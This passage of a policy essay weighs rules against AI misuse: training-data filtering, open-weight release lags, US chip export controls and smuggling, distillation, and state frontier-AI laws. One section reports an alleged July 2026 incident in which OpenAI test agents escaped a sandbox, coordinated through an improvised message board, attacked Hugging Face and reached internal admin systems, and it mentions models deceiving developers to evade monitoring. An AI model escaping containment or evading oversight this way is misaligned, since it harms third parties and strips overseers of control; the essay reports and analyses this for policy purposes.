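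A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7. Anyone could recover about half of the lost ability by using another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

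The cuts' small effect isn't surprising. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, and a company that sells a coding model won't remove its ability to program. Biology may be more promising, because a model can be useful to nearly everyone without knowing much about dangerous viruses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered such material out of the training data of fairly small models. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects, and they resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A rule requiring this kind of filtering would therefore make misuse harder without ruling it out.

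All of these rules have limited reach, because an American or European law binds Moonshot only if the company wants something from America or Europe, such as paying customers. A government could require developers to pass the tests before entering its market, which would influence a company with foreign business but have little effect on one without any. Governments have done little to regulate even the developers they can reach. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

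### Anthropic's position and the replies

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its sales. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one. It called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and said the ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

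Anthropic wants compulsory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. This would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but exempt weaker models such as those from universities and start-ups. Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. It also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation.

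Anthropic has a commercial interest here, whatever its motives. It sells access to hosted models, and open-weight models compete with them on price. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price. The price gap can be much larger. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test that open-weight models fail more often, because nobody can correct them after release, would help Anthropic even if the test were fair. That is a good reason to have someone other than the large developers write the tests, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

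The letter's signatories argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, similarly says that a system that stops one attack can hold off millions more. His company hosts open-weight models and so has an interest in keeping them available. The Next Web reports that it had used GLM-5.2 to help fight off an intrusion. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

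Anthropic's doubts are mainly about biology. It worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. Who is right may well differ between fields, depending largely on how fast defenders can work.

### What a few months are worth

Let *L* be the lag in months between an ability appearing in a hosted model and appearing in a downloadable one, and let *D* be the months defenders need to prepare, counted from the same starting point. If *D* is no larger than *L*, the defences are ready before the weights come out. If *D* is larger, people are exposed for

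*D − L months*

The table compares lags of zero, five and eight months. Five months is about the lag AISI measured for Mythos 5, and eight months assumes that a new rule adds three. The preparation times are invented.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposed with no lag | Exposed with a 5-month lag | Exposed with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a software update | 1 month | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
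| Replace an insecure computer system | 7 months | 7 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Develop and stockpile a vaccine | 36 months | 36 months | 31 months | 28 months |

The lag gives full protection only when defenders need less time than it provides. In the first row, the rule's extra three months add nothing because the defenders have already finished. In the last row, those three months shorten a long period of danger by about a tenth. If attacks come at a steady rate, fewer of them will happen before the vaccine is ready. But the delay helps very little against a group that will attack as soon as it has the model, because the group will attack three months later.

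The table also assumes that defenders start at once and work without stopping. A hospital that waits five months before it begins to replace an insecure system is exposed for seven months, the same as if there had been no lag and it had started at once.

Anyone can read a published correction to open-source software and work out what flaw it fixes, often before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, turned published corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 apiece. Defenders therefore need to count the time until users have installed an update, which can be much longer than the time it takes to write one.

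### Preparing instead of restricting

If time is useful only when defenders use it, governments could put most of their effort into defence, which is roughly what Helen Toner (2025) argues for in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so keeping that ability away from everyone requires restricting more people every year, with more surveillance. New abilities appear in frontier models before they become widely available. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

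*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To prepare for ransomware, a hospital might disconnect old machines from the internet, monitor its network to detect intruders early and keep backups that intruders can't reach. The paper presents such adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, because those controls get harder to maintain as the number of developers grows.

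Preparing for attacks works even if the attacker ignores the law, whether the model was downloaded, stolen or built by a hostile state. Preparation may still require laws, though, because the people who could prevent the damage often don't suffer it. A software company that ships an insecure product loses far less than the hospitals that run it, and a hospital with a tight budget will be tempted to put off spending on defences against an attack that may never come. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to meet basic security standards, but they can easily ignore this advice.

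According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers to check the components they build into a product, including free ones, and making them responsible for the security of the whole. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for a "binding readiness clock", meaning compulsory deadlines, for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Booz Allen sells security services and would profit from such deadlines, but they would at least discourage organisations from wasting the time the lag gives them to prepare.

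Duties like these can work even if criminals and hostile states ignore the law, because the parties that need to act are hospitals, power companies and software makers. Regulators can find and fine these organizations, and already inspect many of them. Lack of money is a more serious obstacle, since a small water company with no security staff can't meet a legal deadline unless it can pay for help.

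Preparation is weakest against engineered viruses, where a single failure would do the most harm. Stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines faster would all reduce the damage, but these measures take years, and open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only months. Preventing biological misuse therefore has to rely more on DNA screening and on developers withholding models or removing dangerous material from the training data. Only a few developers can build such models, and several of them are in China.

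## Have export controls slowed rival developers?

American law can stop other firms from selling a Chinese company the chips it needs, even though it can't order that company to test its models or keep the weights private. The United States has limited such sales since 2022, and its export controls are the largest real test of whether restricting suppliers can slow a rival that refuses to cooperate. The test is hard because China's AI companies have skilled staff, a supportive government and years to find ways around the rules.

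### What the controls cover

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used chips. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with memory from a few firms such as Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. At several of these stages, a government has to deal with only one to three suppliers.

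China has its own chip supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips, SMIC makes them and CXMT supplies memory. SMIC can't buy EUV lithography machines, so it uses an older kind that needs more steps to print small features, which lowers its output and raises its costs.

The American rules apply to finished chips, memory, chipmaking machines and the manufacture of chips for Chinese designers. They also cover chips that foreign firms make with American technology, which is how they bind TSMC. Washington has changed them often:

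| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The US restricts sales to Huawei and presses the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from China |
| October 2022 | Controls begin on all advanced chips and many chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | The limits tighten and extend to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would require licences worldwide, but the Trump administration says in May that it won't enforce it |
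| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it designed to comply with earlier limits; the US lifts this in July |
| By April 2026 | The US allows sales of the more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff |
| November 2026 | New rules cover renting chips abroad, and exports to five more countries |

The November change closed a large gap that had let a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's chips legally rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of compute to a company based in China. The threshold given in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100,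 a chip that first shipped in 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to supply non-American buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion unusually likely.

This rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so nobody can measure its effects yet. The evidence below concerns the weaker rules that came before it.

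### How short of compute is China?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled ones, reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025 and that their share had been falling.

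China's domestic production is nowhere near filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its newest has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power on paper, Huawei's expected output is 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

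The main shortage is in memory. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output by source shows how much still depends on foreign parts:

| Memory used | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

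About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's case is the best evidence that the controls work, because it shows how they hold a company back. Huawei has money and customers but lacks particular machines and parts that the rules keep from it. However, Huawei is only one Chinese supplier, and China's developers don't depend on it. Blablová and Rahman note in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

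Leading Chinese laboratories name a lack of compute as a chief constraint and blame the export controls for it, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic picked these statements to support its case, and a company that is behind has reasons to blame a foreign government. Still, the statements go against the interest of the Chinese government, which would like Washington to think the controls are futile.

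### The gap between the models

If less compute means worse models, China's models should trail America's. They do, though by how much depends on who is measuring:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023, on an index of general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
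| DeepSeek | The same model, by its developer's own account | 3 to 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| Stanford's AI Index | Scores of the top models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. Stanford's researchers conclude that the gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). These findings conflict less than they seem to, because when models improve quickly, one can be several months behind another and still score only a few percent lower on a test that is fairly easy for both.

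Developers' own tests also make their models look better than government tests do. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), took the launch as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. But in the government hacking tests that month, the model scored less than half as well as the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) and DeepSeek likewise disagreed about V4 in April, although the Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, considers DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

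None of these measures shows the gap growing since the controls began, and the most recent ones suggest it has shrunk, even though China's share of the world's compute has fallen. Either compute matters less than policymakers assume, or Chinese developers have been gaining capabilities in ways that the figures for legal chips don't capture.

### Smuggled chips

Buyers and sellers of smuggled chips try to hide them, so any total is an estimate. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

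Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted this number a little because some allegations will be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about 25% of smuggling is detected but considered anything from 10% to 80% possible, which would make the true total between 1.25 and 10 times the detected amount. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

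The other method starts inside China and multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method produced an estimate of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

The rough agreement is reassuring, but the methods share some evidence. The dealer method also draws on earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, whose researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A later estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, started from the CNAS figure, so the three published estimates are similar in size but not fully independent.

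Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, but seldom by a factor of six. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of them reached China within about two months in the spring of 2025. A plea deal in a smaller case covered about 1,800 chips believed to have reached China. Most of the other allegations in Epoch AI's tally remain unproven.

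Becker's model helps explain why the trade continues. One dealer in the tally charged $230 million for chips that would have cost $180 million from the manufacturer. An American executive who arranges such a sale risks prison and the loss of a career, but a dealer in Shenzhen risks little, because selling these chips isn't a crime in China. As with drug ingredients, the law works best against the large, respectable companies in the supply chain.

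### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Smugglers have evaded export controls on advanced chips. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

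Much of the questioning at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled the rest (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

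*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes warning signs about Megaspeed that a careful supplier might have noticed. In October 2023, the Commerce Department barred AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new Singapore company, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other firms kept supplying it.

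McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that the hearings showed at least a massive compliance failure, and the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. The case fits Kraakman's warning about gatekeepers who earn their income from the clients they are supposed to check. Penalties ought to deter a company as rich and visible as Nvidia, but the old rule depended mostly on where a customer had its headquarters, and a new company in Singapore could truthfully say it was based there. Congress may pass a stricter law, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations. That requirement would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

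### Rented chips and copied answers

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent restricted chips instead of smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia. No public figure exists for the total rented, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the bottom of that range is about the same as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, so renting may well have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. Renting was also easier to stop, since data centres stay in one place and bill their customers.

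Distillation requires access only to a rival model's answers, not to the rival's chips. Copying those answers spares a developer much of the expensive trial and error that went into producing them. Anthropic and other American companies prohibit distillation, so laboratories get around the ban by opening thousands of accounts under false names. In Senate testimony titled *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security argued that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up for their shortage of compute (Chhabra, 2025).

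The accusation comes from the companies whose products are being copied, but a former ByteDance researcher has also described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid building their own data. It is unclear how much ability distillation transfers, because no outsider can repeat a Chinese laboratory's training with the copied answers removed and compare the results. A model trained only on another model's outputs would tend to stay behind it, so distillation better explains why Chinese models are close to the leading models than how they could overtake them.

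Chip controls can't stop distillation, although a laboratory short of chips can do less training on the model outputs it collects. The better defences are the same as for any misuse of a hosted model: customer checks, monitoring for unusual patterns and bans. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for rival American developers to share information about them.

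### How efficiency shrinks a lead in compute

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose that the leader trains a model today and its rival has only a tenth as much compute. The rival can match that model once efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes *t* years, where

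*6ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years*

or about 15 months. A tenfold advantage in hardware therefore gives the leader just over a year with any particular ability.

This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, that the rival learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does, that the improvements work equally well with less compute, and that the rival's compute stays the same. It also assumes that nothing else holds the rival back, such as a lack of data or staff. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

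| Change to the example | Time to match the model |
|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
| Efficiency improves threefold a year, the low end of Barnett's range | 25 months |
| Efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the high end | 7 months |
| The rival learns of each improvement six months late | 21 months |
| The rival's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 10 months |

The growth rate in the last row is Epoch AI's figure for how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024. If the leader's compute also grows at this rate, the rival reaches each new level of ability about ten months after the leader.

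Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' abilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

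An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 20 times that many chips into China by the end of 2025. No plausible amount of enforcement would keep a determined state from gathering enough chips for one such run.

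But a developer needs many more chips than the final training run uses, because it also has to test ideas, most of which fail, and then serve its customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The controls may therefore limit how many experiments a Chinese laboratory can run, and how many people can use its models, more than they limit the size of its best model. Such a shortage would slow progress even if the laboratory could still train each model it wanted to.

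### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody knows how China would have done without the export controls. Even without them, American firms would probably have had more compute because they have more money. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the reason China has a small share of the world's AI chips must be that its companies have less money to buy them.

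Timing makes the effect of the controls harder to measure. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and parts before each tightening, so a rule from 2022 or 2023 may only now be having its full effect. They could also buy some chips lawfully for much of the period, and Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Studies of the controls therefore cover a series of partial and changing rules.

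China's own policies have added to its chip shortage. After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip, and it later discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* estimated possible sales to China at 700,000 to 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, and Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000. Sales on that scale would have roughly tripled the supply. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is more than twice as high, in which case the sales would have doubled the supply. China's government has therefore chosen to accept part of the present shortage in order to build up domestic industry.

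Critics regard China's domestic chip industry as the controls' worst side effect, because a customer who can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main programmes to replace foreign chips years before the controls, and that those programmes have not produced a competitor to Nvidia. The controls have probably given Huawei more customers while denying it the chipmaking machines it needs to serve them well, and so far the lack of machines seems to matter more. This could change in the 2030s if China learns to make EUV machines.

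### Two readings of the same record

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful". It argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation, so closing the loopholes could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic lobbies for these controls and competes with the companies they hurt. Its argument is also hard to test, because Anthropic could cite a wider gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrower one as a reason to tighten them.

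Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more doubtful. The London think tank accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It thinks smuggling will persist and developers will keep replacing hardware with better algorithms. It would keep the controls and add others, such as checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud, because it expects several barriers to be harder to get round than one.

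Chatham House and Anthropic disagree mainly about algorithms. Chatham House treats efficiency as a substitute for chips. Anthropic replies that efficiency multiplies whatever compute a laboratory has, and that finding better algorithms itself takes compute. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic above. For any fixed ability, such as help with making a virus, efficiency eventually makes up for the missing chips, so Chatham House is right. In a continuing race, the side with more compute benefits from the same discoveries and stays ahead, which supports Anthropic. The fixed ability matters more for preventing misuse, because a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when America develops a better model.

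Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, published on the legal site Lawfare, reject the strategy of denying rivals access to technology. They argue that rivals narrowed the gap during three years of chip restrictions, and that extending controls to the models themselves would be worse. Their main example is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The next day, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

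Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, and most of the growth on OpenRouter probably reflects low prices. But the argument about trust is a good one. Chips take years to replace, while a customer can switch models in an afternoon, so a sudden ban drives away lawful foreign users faster than it weakens a rival state. Foreign-born researchers also make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories, and a ban on foreigners stops them from doing their own work. These objections apply to blanket bans, but much less to requiring a developer to check its customers and shut down accounts used to copy its model.

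### How long a delay?

The controls have not prevented Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier, and the calculation about 32,000 chips suggests that they never could have. But they have clearly reduced the compute those companies can use. The United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. If efficiency improves sixfold and both countries' compute grows 2.5-fold each year, that disadvantage should put China very roughly nine months behind, which is not far from the seven months that Epoch AI observes.

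If China would have had a third as much compute as the United States without controls, the expected gap would be about five months, so the controls would account for roughly four months of delay. The one-third figure is invented, since nobody can observe the real one. The match with the observed gap may be partly luck, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute the best laboratory in each country can use, and distillation should have made the gap smaller. A delay of a few months is still the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but we can't rule out that there was no delay.

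Export controls have slowed China's AI developers by a few months, which contradicts the claim that rules have no effect on adversaries who ignore the law. Chinese companies had strong reasons to evade the controls and often did, but they still ended up with fewer chips, higher costs and delays. The controls only delay China in gaining any given ability, and the delay lasts only as long as Washington keeps enforcing rules that it has loosened or abandoned several times since 2022.

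## Do binding rules change what frontier developers do?

Export controls hinder a rival through its suppliers, whereas laws on frontier developers apply to the companies that build the models. A law-abiding company can endanger the public without meaning to, and it may take fewer precautions than it would if its competitors had to take them too. Sceptics expect little from these laws because they think the laws bind only firms that were already careful. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports the point about unintended danger and gives some support to the point about competitors.

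### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents inside a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. California later sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards when it tests models, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

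OpenAI had received a warning weeks earlier, on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. The agents also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into an account at another service.

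The complaint is one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days, but if every large developer has the problem, that is a reason for a general rule. The objection that bad actors ignore the law does not apply here, because no criminal or hostile state took part in the attack and courts can easily reach OpenAI.

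### Why lawful companies may need a rule

A careful developer can lose profits to its competitors. Suppose two developers each choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another month. The invented numbers below show the first developer's expected profit after subtracting its share of the losses from any disaster. The second developer's profits are the same with the roles reversed.

| First company's choice | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
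|---|---|---|
| Test for a month | 12 | 6 |
| Release now | 14 | 10 |

Releasing now is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both companies release and earn 10 each, although they would each earn 12 if both tested. A penalty of 5 for skipping the test cuts the profit from an early release to 9 if the rival tests and 5 if it doesn't, so testing becomes more profitable either way. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to support a rule that binds it, if the rule also binds its competitors. The rule does not protect it from a competitor the law cannot reach.

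In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also reward care. He says he asked new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which Anthropic safety practice had persuaded them to join, and that those employers usually then took more interest in the practice. He accepts that a race to the bottom is "very real". His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and competition for staff had not stopped three leading companies' models from escaping their tests.

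A hostile state can gain new abilities by stealing a lawful company's model weights, so the company's precautions directly affect what that state can do. A developer has good reason to protect an expensive model, but if a thief uses the model to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's test agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical internal systems. A company with such weaknesses would probably struggle to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

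Governments also need facts that only the companies have. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Legislators deciding how to regulate such tests would want to know how often this happens, how far the agents get and which precautions work. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed. The report presents California's law mainly as a way to produce that evidence.

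### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). John Bailey compares them in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

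| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training compute above which a model counts | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No threshold |
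| Compulsory yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

KPMG (2026) confirms the revenue threshold for all three states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the staggered dates in Illinois.

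SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, how it responds to the results and how it protects unreleased weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one way this could happen. The company may change its plan but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

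The law also protects certain whistleblowers, bans false statements about catastrophic risk and requires a public report with each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's law was at first rather different from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois added yearly audits, which the law firm Akerman describes as the first of their kind in any state.

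In Europe, developers of the largest models must test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

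California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a spy copied a model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt as a result.

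The Hugging Face attack also fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It had opposed the law before it passed, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information.

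The compute threshold may leave another gap, because duties attached to each new frontier model can miss capable models trained with less compute. Jared Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that a state could demand a release report for one model and not for another that is just as capable. A company that has trained a single model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer and, if its revenue is high enough, still needs a safety plan. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

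### How large are the fines?

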